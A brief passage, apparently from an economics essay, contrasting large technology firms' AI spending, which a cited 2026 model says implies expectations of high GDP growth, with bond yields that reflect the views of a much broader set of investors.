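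Corporate investment suggests different expectations from those implied by bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter in which large technology companies' current level of AI spending makes sense only if they expect high GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. That estimate reflects the beliefs of a few companies that would profit most from an AI boom, while bond yields reflect the beliefs of far more investors, many of whom may hardly have considered the question.
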